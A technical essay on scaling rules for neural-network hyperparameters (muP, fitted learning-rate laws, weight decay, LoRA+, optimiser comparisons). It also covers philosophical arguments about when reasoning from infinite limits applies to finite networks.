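Width theory keeps the number of training steps fixed, so muP gives no rule for longer runs. Developers fill the gap with fitted rules. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, uses muP to transfer the learning rate across widths and then adjusts it for the number of steps T:

η(T) = η(T₀) × (T/T₀)^(−1/3)

At 5,000 steps, a base learning rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for widths of 128, 256 and 512. Apte checked the cube-root rule at width 256 for runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, then used it for runs of up to 376,000. For the longest run, the rule lowers the rate to 0.0048, about a quarter of what muP alone would have given. But that run was 19 times as long as any in the check, and its model was twice as wide as any in the width test, so the final rate is an extrapolation in both run length and width.

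*Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, takes a similar approach. Learning rates tuned with muP at 30 million parameters needed little adjustment at 1 billion. For training length, the paper reports an observed square-root rule instead of the cube-root rule. Between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, the square-root rule changes the learning rate by a factor of 10, compared with 4.6 under the cube-root rule. The paper also raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and warns that these two square-root rules may not hold elsewhere.

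The fitted laws disagree even more. The table gives the factor by which each one multiplies the learning rate.

| Rule | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the tokens | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| muP, hidden layers at fixed depth | 0.32 | no rule | no rule |
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.75 | 0.75 | grows with compute |
| Li and colleagues | 0.19 | 2.0 | grows with data |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.7 | grows with data |
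| *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* | 0.60 | 0.45 | fixed |

Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement about data. With a fixed batch, ten times as many tokens means ten times as many steps, and the cube-root rule multiplies the learning rate by 0.46, close to the fitted 0.45. In the Step Law, the same increase in tokens comes with a 3.7-fold larger batch and only 2.7 times as many steps. Combining the square-root rule for batch size with the cube-root rule for steps then multiplies the learning rate by 1.4, also an increase but smaller than the fitted 2.0. A developer who takes the learning rate from the Step Law but keeps the batch size fixed would raise the rate as data grows, when they should probably lower it.

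*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) builds the distinction into a single law for the loss, with separate terms for model size, training steps and batch size, and correctly recovers how the best batch size scales. To see why such a law can work, suppose one part of the loss falls as 1/T^p with the number of steps T and another as 1/B^q with the batch size B. The number of tokens D is T × B, so for a fixed D, a larger batch leaves fewer steps. The two parts balance when B is proportional to D^(p/(p+q)), regardless of model size. Li and colleagues and Romanyukov and colleagues both found that the best batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly on the number of parameters, although their exponents for batch size were 0.57 and 0.93.

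Weight decay also needs a rule. An update's effect on the weights fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Training on D tokens in batches of B tokens takes D/B steps, so an update lasts for a fraction B/(ηλD) of training. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Power Lines* that, for a given model and dataset, the best λ doubles when the batch size doubles, which keeps this fraction constant. As models and datasets grow, the best fraction follows a power law in tokens per parameter. So even a developer who takes the learning rate from muP may need a fitted curve for weight decay.

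### Deeper models and new datasets

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, gave muP a harder test by transferring a learning rate between datasets. They tuned it on CIFAR images, using a 12-layer vision transformer of width 128, then used it on ImageNet without further search. muP's originators had tuned the small model on the same data as the large one and cautioned that settings might not transfer between datasets, so Hou and colleagues call their test an extended use of muP.

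Their own method, UDVR, fixes the size of the weight vectors in paired layers and stores the scale separately. Its learning rates depend only on each layer's shape and one constant, which they also chose on CIFAR. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | muP | UDVR | Standard, tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.2% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| ViT-B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Swin-T | 79.4% | 79.4% | 80.4% |
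| Swin-B | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.5% |

For the first three models, muP came within about a point of the tuned result, although both the width and the dataset had changed. It fell 2.6 points short on Swin-B, a transformer with 24 blocks in four stages. That model fitted even its training data less well than its rivals, which suggests that its steps were too large. A theory that covers only width would be expected to have this problem. Hou and colleagues didn't test a version of muP with a depth rule, such as CompleteP.

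With the fitted constant, UDVR lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR at widths of 512 and above, and halving the constant restored almost all of it. The original constant worked on ImageNet at a width of 768, so the safe range appears to depend on the data. Hou and colleagues trained each ImageNet model only once per setting, so the small differences in the table are unreliable, but Swin-B's shortfall is probably too large to be chance.

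### Unequal learning rates for fine-tuning

LoRA is a popular method for fine-tuning large models with little memory. It freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction, BA, that is added to it. The matrix A compresses n inputs to a small number r of values, and B expands them back to n outputs. A starts with random entries and B with zeros.

The best learning rates for A and B scale differently with the width n. Each output of A sums n terms, so A needs a rate proportional to 1/n, like the hidden layers in muP. Each output of B sums only r terms, so B's rate can stay constant. If both matrices share a rate proportional to 1/n, B barely changes in a wide model. If they share a constant rate, A's steps become too large. A compromise rate still leaves one matrix learning too slowly.

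Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) therefore gave B a higher learning rate than A in *LoRA+*. They reported accuracy gains of 1% to 2% and training up to twice as fast, with no extra computation per step. The width argument implies that the ratio of the two rates should grow in proportion to n, but it doesn't give the constant. Practitioners choose the ratio by experiment, and 16 is a common value.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA with variants over a range of learning rates, including LoRA+ with B's rate set to 16 times A's. Ordinary LoRA's average score rose from 54.2 at a rate of 0.000001 to 90.8 at 0.0005. LoRA+ was ahead at low rates, but its lead faded as ordinary LoRA approached its best performance. At a base rate of 0.00001, LoRA+ trains B at 0.00016, which is already in the range where ordinary LoRA does well. Much of the advantage may therefore come from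 a higher learning rate rather than from using different rates for A and B.

*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four other variants, PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA. They performed about as well as ordinary LoRA once every method had a tuned learning rate. PiSSA consistently needed a lower rate than LoRA, so testing both at the same rate would put one of them at a disadvantage. The study's main comparison didn't include LoRA+.

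The sweeps cast doubt on the practical gain from LoRA+ at ordinary widths, though its derivation can still be correct about very wide models. LoRA+ reduces the harm from a learning rate that is too low, which is useful to people who can't search for a better one, but those who can may get nearly the same result from ordinary LoRA.

### Comparing optimisers

A poor scaling rule can also make a good optimiser look bad. If researchers tune two optimisers on a small model and reuse the settings on a large one, the comparison depends on how well each optimiser's settings transfer.

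*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu et al., 2025) tested whether Muon, Shampoo and other optimisers that process whole weight matrices keep their advantage over AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, in larger models. Earlier studies had disagreed. With learning rates scaled according to muP and weight decay scaled as 1/width, Muon trained language models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and Shampoo trained them 1.3 times as fast. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

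muP's rules weren't enough on their own. The best learning rate still drifted with width, because the networks were too narrow to follow the infinite-width prediction closely. Qiu and colleagues reduced the drift by dividing large matrices into blocks and by directly controlling how far each update could stretch a vector. In this case the limit supplied a good first approximation, and measurements on finite networks showed where it needed correcting.

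*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests a version of Muon that keeps the size of the weights fixed, with and without a set of transfer rules called HyperP. Without the rules, the best learning rate changed with depth. The optimiser was briefly competitive at intermediate sizes, but its relative compute efficiency eventually fell to 0.70, so it needed about 1.4 times as much compute for the same result.

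Researchers can also compare optimisers fairly without a theory of width. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a learning rate curve of the form a(b + P)^d to each optimiser, where P is the number of non-embedding parameters. The constant b keeps the predicted rate bounded for very small models. This method requires a separate search for each optimiser, but it doesn't assume that one rule suits them all.

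Apte compares ordinary Muon with a version whose weight decay shrinks as the learning rate falls. The new version reached the same loss in up to 29% fewer steps, with gains at all four model sizes. But both versions used the same learning rate, which Apte had derived from short runs with AdamW. Without a search for each version's best rate, we can't tell how much of the gain would remain if both used their best rates.

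## When is it sound to reason from an infinite limit to a finite network?

A rule derived from a limit can fail on a real network even if the derivation is correct. Statisticians have the same problem, because many of their guarantees are for infinitely large samples. Lucien Le Cam, who developed much of large-sample theory, wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

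Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes this remark and illustrates it with a deliberately absurd method. The statistician answers 42 if there are fewer than 10 billion observations, and otherwise uses maximum likelihood, a standard way of estimating unknown quantities. In the limit this method is exactly as good as maximum likelihood, because changing the start of a sequence doesn't change its limit.

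A convergence rate isn't enough by itself, because its constants may be unknown or, as in Zhu's theorem, so large that the guarantee starts at quadrillions of neurons. Le Cam wanted to turn his limit theorems into bounds for finite samples, but the bounds he could prove were often too crude to use. He therefore advised readers to treat a limit theorem as a suggestion and check the suggested method on the case at hand.

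Geyer goes further and removes the sample size, n, from the argument. The usual formulas for maximum likelihood are accurate if the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a quadratic function with constant curvature. This condition applies to one model and one dataset, so a statistician can check it without imagining a larger sample. In a genetics example, Geyer found that the usual formulas needed a correction with 500 individuals but not with 2,000.

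Chizat and colleagues derived a criterion for lazy training that applies at any width. A designer who wants to use the kernel formulas can therefore check whether they hold for a finite network by measuring how much the gradient changes during training.

### Limits of properties and limits of systems

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two things that people produce when they take a limit. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties roughly match those of the real system. For example, the formula v = gt is an approximation of the speed of a stone that has just started falling through thin air. A stone falling in a vacuum, which obeys the formula exactly, is an idealisation.

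An approximation doesn't always have a matching idealisation. Norton illustrates this by enlarging a sphere of radius 1 in three ways and tracking the ratio of its surface area to its volume.

| How the sphere grows | Limit of the ratio | Infinite shape | Ratio for the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a longer and longer capsule | 2 | cylinder | 2 |
| Into a longer and longer ellipsoid | 3π/4, or about 2.36 | cylinder | 2 |
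| Equally in all directions | 0 | none | none |

There is no infinite sphere, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre. For a very long ellipsoid with semi-minor axes of length 1, 2.36 is an excellent approximation to the ratio of surface area to volume. Using an infinite cylinder of radius 1 to calculate that ratio gives 2, which is 15% too low.

It's easy to make this mistake with the kernel limit, in which the output changes during training although the movement of any single weight tends to zero as width grows. If the weights of an infinite network stayed still, its output couldn't change. Theorists avoid this contradiction by taking limits of the output and the kernel, which are properties of finite networks, instead of reasoning about an infinite list of motionless weights.

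When a finite system and its infinite counterpart disagree, Norton gives priority to the finite one. For example, an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving from rest without any cause, which no finite chain can do. Physicists add conditions to the infinite model to exclude this behavior, rather than conclude that long finite chains might show it. Weight sharing has no effect in infinitely wide convolutional networks without pooling. By the same reasoning, this is a reason to distrust the limit for narrower networks, not to stop sharing weights.

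### Behaviour on the way to the limit

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, examines a sequence of functions with N = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- g(x) = −1 if x is below −1/N
- g(x) = Nx if x is between −1/N and 1/N
- g(x) = 1 if x is above 1/N

Every function in the sequence is continuous, but the sloping middle part gets steeper as N grows, and the limit function jumps at zero. We therefore can't use the limit to decide whether g is continuous, but we can use it to calculate most of g's values. For N = 1,000, the function equals its limit exactly except where x is within 0.001 of zero.

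In a standard model of a magnet, the magnetisation behaves much like g. It flips as the applied magnetic field passes through zero, and the flip is steeper in a model with more atoms. Butterfield argues that finite systems already show a weaker version of the limiting behaviour, here a very steep change, and that only this weaker version is physically real. On this view, physicists are right to use an infinite limit when it simplifies the mathematics and gives accurate enough answers.

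The same functions show that the order of two limits can matter. If N goes to infinity first, g(x) becomes 1 for any positive x, and it stays at 1 as x then shrinks toward zero. If x goes to zero first, g(x) becomes 0 for every N, and it stays at 0 as N then grows. Neither answer is right for N = 1,000 and x = 0.0003, where g is 0.3. Near zero, the value depends only on the product Nx.

Width and training time can interact in the same way. Suppose that in a network of width n, each training step moves a hidden neuron's value by 1/√n, always in the same direction, so T steps move it by T/√n. This movement goes to zero as the width grows if the number of steps is fixed, but at any fixed width it grows without limit as training continues. At a width of 10,000, the movement is 0.1 after 10 steps and 10 after 1,000 steps. Real training slows down as the errors shrink, so T/√n is not a general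 law, but the example shows why a theorem for a fixed number of steps may not apply to a run with more steps than neurons. The ratio of depth to width that Hanin and Nica studied causes a similar problem.

Butterfield also discusses a case in which reasoning from a limit works well. A roulette wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and an unknown bias toward some stopping positions. Henri Poincaré proved that the chance of red tends to one half as N grows, provided that the probability density of the stopping position has a slope of at most some number M. A short calculation turns this into a bound for every even N. Each arc covers an angle of 2π/N, so the chances of two neighbouring arcs differ by at most M(2π/N)². Adding up the N/2 pairs gives

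|chance of red − chance of black| ≤ 2π²M/N

If M is 0.16, which allows a density that varies smoothly between zero and twice its average, the difference is at most 9 percentage points for 36 arcs and 0.9 for 360. Calculating these bounds requires a value for M, which the limit theorem doesn't supply. For a network, the quantities corresponding to M include the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel and the number of training examples.

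N cannot grow forever on a real wheel, because the arcs would eventually be thinner than an atom. Butterfield points out that many models become unrealistic like this long before their limit, and that this is harmless if the limiting behaviour appears much earlier. Networks also become unrealistic on the way to the kernel limit, since nobody would train one with quadrillions of neurons on 16 examples. The kernel limit is therefore useful only where kernel behaviour appears at far smaller widths.

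### Explanations that seem to need infinity

Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that some infinite limits are more than a convenience. When water boils or a heated magnet loses its magnetism, thermodynamics describes the change with a singularity, a point where a quantity or its rate of change jumps. Statistical mechanics derives the same quantities from a sum with one positive exponential for each possible arrangement of the atoms. A finite sum of this kind is always smooth, so only an infinite system can have a singularity. Batterman regards the phase change as a real discontinuity, which a smooth curve can't represent, however steep it is.

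The other example is a dripping tap. Just before a drop breaks off, the neck of water becomes thinner than any other visible length, and from then on its shape changes only in scale. The equations for a continuous fluid explain why drops formed in very different ways break in the same way, although real water consists of molecules. Batterman (2008) calls such idealisations "explanatorily ineliminable" and argues that even a completely detailed description without any idealisation wouldn't provide a full understanding.

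Norton replies that a finite number of atoms can't produce a true discontinuity, so an experiment that established one would refute the atomic theory of matter. In the successful calculations, physicists take limits of the properties of finite systems and never need an actual infinite system.

The dispute matters less to network designers than it might seem. Yang and Hu proved a division between scalings under which a network learns features and scalings under which its training follows a fixed kernel, but this division is sharp only at infinite width. It helps explain why many different scalings lead to just two kinds of training, which is the explanatory role Batterman gives to limits. But at a width of 4,096, a network can lie anywhere between the two, and the division doesn't determine where a particular network lies.

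Batterman also distinguishes controllable idealisations from uncontrollable ones, which is more helpful for design. An idealisation is controllable if theory can correct for it, as an engineer can add friction to a calculation for a frictionless slope. By this standard, the kernel limit is controllable before training, since Guillen and colleagues calculated corrections that were accurate down to widths of about 20. It is largely uncontrollable for ordinary training, because small corrections to a fixed kernel miss most of the effect of feature learning.

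Physics has a well-known example of the same failure. Mean-field theory replaces the effect of an atom's neighbours with an average and takes the number of atoms to infinity. It correctly predicts that a magnet has a critical temperature, and that the magnetisation just below it grows as a power of the distance from that temperature. But the predicted power is 0.5, and experiments give about 0.325. At 1% below the critical temperature, leaving aside constants, the predicted magnetisation is 0.10 and the observed one is 0.22. Similarly, the kernel limit correctly predicts that errors fall as a power of the amount of data but gets the power wrong.

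### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues defend the use of limits with a more general idea, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a real network is a noisy, finite version of an infinite one, and a larger network has a smaller error. Width and depth work like the number of cells in a simulation of heat spreading through a metal plate, where dividing space and time into smaller cells brings the result closer to the exact solution. They think that much of the theory of large models depends on this hypothesis, but acknowledge that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it.

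In this formulation, finite size usually makes a network perform worse but saves data, time, memory and compute. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks a general benefit that they couldn't get any other way.

In a possible counterexample to the hypothesis, Vyas and colleagues found that some of their networks became less accurate as they widened toward the kernel limit. The narrower networks had the advantage of learning features, but infinitely wide networks can learn features too, in the muP limit. So the experiment is strong evidence against using the kernel limit for those networks, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

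The learning rate provides another test, because Simon and colleagues suggest that a finite step size may also be a kind of discretisation. When a network trains by gradient descent on all its data at once, with learning rate η, the sharpness of the loss tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay there. Infinitely small steps would not impose this limit. Large steps therefore keep the network in flatter regions of the loss, which sometimes improves its accuracy on new data. Researchers have closely reproduced the training of realistic networks, for several optimisers that use all the data at once, by adding a penalty for curvature to a continuous flow, so networks can also get this benefit without finite steps.

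In both cases, defenders of the hypothesis can save it by choosing a different limit or adding a term to the one they have. This makes it hard to refute, because a critic would have to rule out every alternative. It would be easier to test if its defenders named the limit, the quantity and the permitted error in advance. For example, they could predict that under muP, with a given dataset and number of steps, the loss at width 4,096 will be within 1% of its value at infinite width.

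The success of larger models is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that loss will fall as networks grow, but so would many theories in which networks don't approach any of the limits theorists have studied. Even if the hypothesis is true, a designer still needs to know how large the error is at a given network size. Simon and colleagues themselves say that muP's asymptotic theory doesn't fully account for learning rate transfer, since the usefulness of transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise.

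### Is a network like a gas?

The comparison between networks and gases is weakest in the number of components. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so random fluctuations of relative size 1/√N are smaller than one part in 100 billion. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, 1/√N is 1.6%.

Like a network, a gas has more than one limit, and Norton describes three. In the table, N is the number of molecules, d is their diameter and n is the width of a network.

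| System | What grows | What stays fixed | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | N and the volume | N divided by the volume | a large sample without edge effects |
| Gas | N, while d shrinks | Nd³ and the volume | matter without thermal fluctuations |
| Gas | N, while d shrinks | Nd² | a very thin gas whose molecules still collide |
| Network | n, with output factor 1/√n | depth, data and training steps | training with fixed features |
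| Network | n, with output factor 1/n | depth, data and training steps | training that changes the features |
| Network | n and the depth | their ratio | a kernel that stays random and moves |

The second and third gas limits don't produce a usable infinite gas. In the second, some points in space keep switching between full and empty as the molecules get smaller. In the third, the molecules shrink to points, and the laws of motion no longer determine how two of them bounce off each other. Physicists can still use these limits because the averages they care about converge.

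Gases and networks both have more than one limit, but they differ in how people can choose between them. A physicist can measure how dense a gas is and how large its molecules are, and pick a limit that suits those values. A network's width isn't enough to pick one, since the student network with 200 neurons was lazy with one output multiplier and learned features with another. A designer who knows only the width and depth would have to measure how far the features move before deciding which limit to use.

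There is more than one way to take a network's depth to infinity. If each block's contribution shrinks as 1/L, where L is the depth, the hidden values change smoothly from layer to layer in the limit, whereas if it shrinks as 1/√L, they follow a random walk. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which of these limits is more important.

People trust the gas laws because they have tested them on real gases. Experiments established Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, long before physicists derived it from molecules. The analogy with gases therefore supports using an infinite limit only where someone has tested its predictions on real networks.

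### Errors that limit-based design invites

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that researchers often fail to identify where an improvement comes from. They cite work by Melis and colleagues, who re-examined a series of language models with supposedly better architectures and found that the gains had come from better tuning. When every model was tuned with the same care, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

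Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise theorems that make an experiment seem more authoritative without supporting its conclusion. The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser included a convergence proof for convex problems, although people mainly wanted to use Adam on neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam still became the usual optimiser for language models, so a method's success is poor evidence for the theorem published with it.

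Both mistakes are easy to make with infinite-width theory because each design comes with a derivation that seems to explain its success. The table lists six errors, each with a case where someone made it or easily could have.

| Error | Case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an assumption unmeasured | natural gradient descent, whose stability condition failed at every width tested | measure the assumed quantity during training |
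| Dropping a theoretical constant | NeuralUCB, which its designers tested with a hand-picked exploration constant | run the algorithm with the constant from the theorem |
| Omitting a simple baseline | kernel scores for architectures, which did no better than counting parameters | compare with the simplest tuned alternative |
| Training too briefly | wide residual networks, which forgot less after five epochs per task but not after 50 | train until the network has learned each task |
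| Choosing the limit after seeing the result | standard parameterisation, for which theorists found a limit that allows the feature learning seen in practice | test a new prediction of the chosen limit |
| Taking success as proof of the derivation | muP, whose advantage may come from its embedding learning rate or from weight decay | change one ingredient at a time |

If researchers replace a constant from the theory, their experiment tests a different algorithm from the one in their theorem. The experiment can show that the modified algorithm works, but the guarantee covers only the original. Wenger and colleagues report the same mismatch between theorem and experiment in kernel-based bandit algorithms that choose their actions by other rules, including Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the model's uncertain predictions.

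Choosing a limit after seeing the result is harder to recognise, because theorists ought to abandon a limit that fails, and they have many others to choose from. Suppose the best learning rate falls from 0.008 at width 256 to 0.002 at width 4,096. A power law with exponent −1/2 fits both points exactly, but some power law would fit any two points. If a theorist then finds a limit that implies this exponent, the same two measurements can't also test it. A third measurement at width 65,536 could, since the law predicts a rate of 0.0005 there.

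Haas and colleagues avoided this error in their work on the standard parameterisation. Their limit for the cross-entropy loss explained existing observations and also led to a new prediction about muP, which their experiments confirmed.

A successful rule may also have more than one possible derivation. To find out which is right, researchers need a case where the derivations predict different results. Kosson and colleagues created such a case for muP by holding the size of the weights fixed and comparing short runs with long ones.

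### Checking a limit against real networks

The most direct check is to train networks at several widths, including the target width, and compare each with the prediction from the limit. Suppose the prediction is off by 8% at width 256 and by 4% at width 1,024. The error is then falling as 1/√n, where n is the width, and should be 2% at width 4,096. If it is still 4% there, the network has stopped approaching the predicted limit, and testing only up to width 1,024 would have been misleading. Repeating some runs is also necessary, because a difference of 2% means little if repeated runs at the same width differ by 3%.

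For learning rate transfer, this check conflicts with the purpose of the method, which is to avoid a search on the large model. A smaller check is to train the large model three times, at the transferred rate, a higher rate and a lower rate, which would reveal a large error. Alternatively, someone can do the full search once for a type of model, as Lingle did at 10 billion parameters, and others can rely on the result as long as their models and training are similar.

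Measuring an assumed quantity only at the start of training isn't enough. An early measurement of the alignment ratio, for example, would have supported muP's theory. Where researchers measure also matters. The stability condition for natural gradient descent concerns a whole region of weights, so measurements along the path of training would better show whether the optimiser will work.

The usual test of a muP implementation is a coordinate check. A programmer trains networks of several widths for a few steps and records the typical size of the values in each layer, which shouldn't depend on the width. If one layer's values grow as √n, doubling whenever the width quadruples, the learning rate or initial variance is probably wrong somewhere before that point. Because the check runs for only a few steps, it takes little compute but can't detect problems that develop later. Hyperparameters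 can also sometimes transfer between widths even when the check fails, as happened with the hybrid models.

Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time, help find the source of an improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that ablations are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. One reason is that two parts can do the same job. For example, muP's lower learning rate for wide networks and an extra warmup can both prevent instability early in training. If a method uses both, removing either one might change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both together would reveal their effect.

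A baseline needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with. If researchers try 20 settings for a method derived from a limit but use the default settings for the baseline, the method may do better only because it was tuned more. The comparisons of LoRA+ with ordinary LoRA showed how much a well-tuned baseline can matter.
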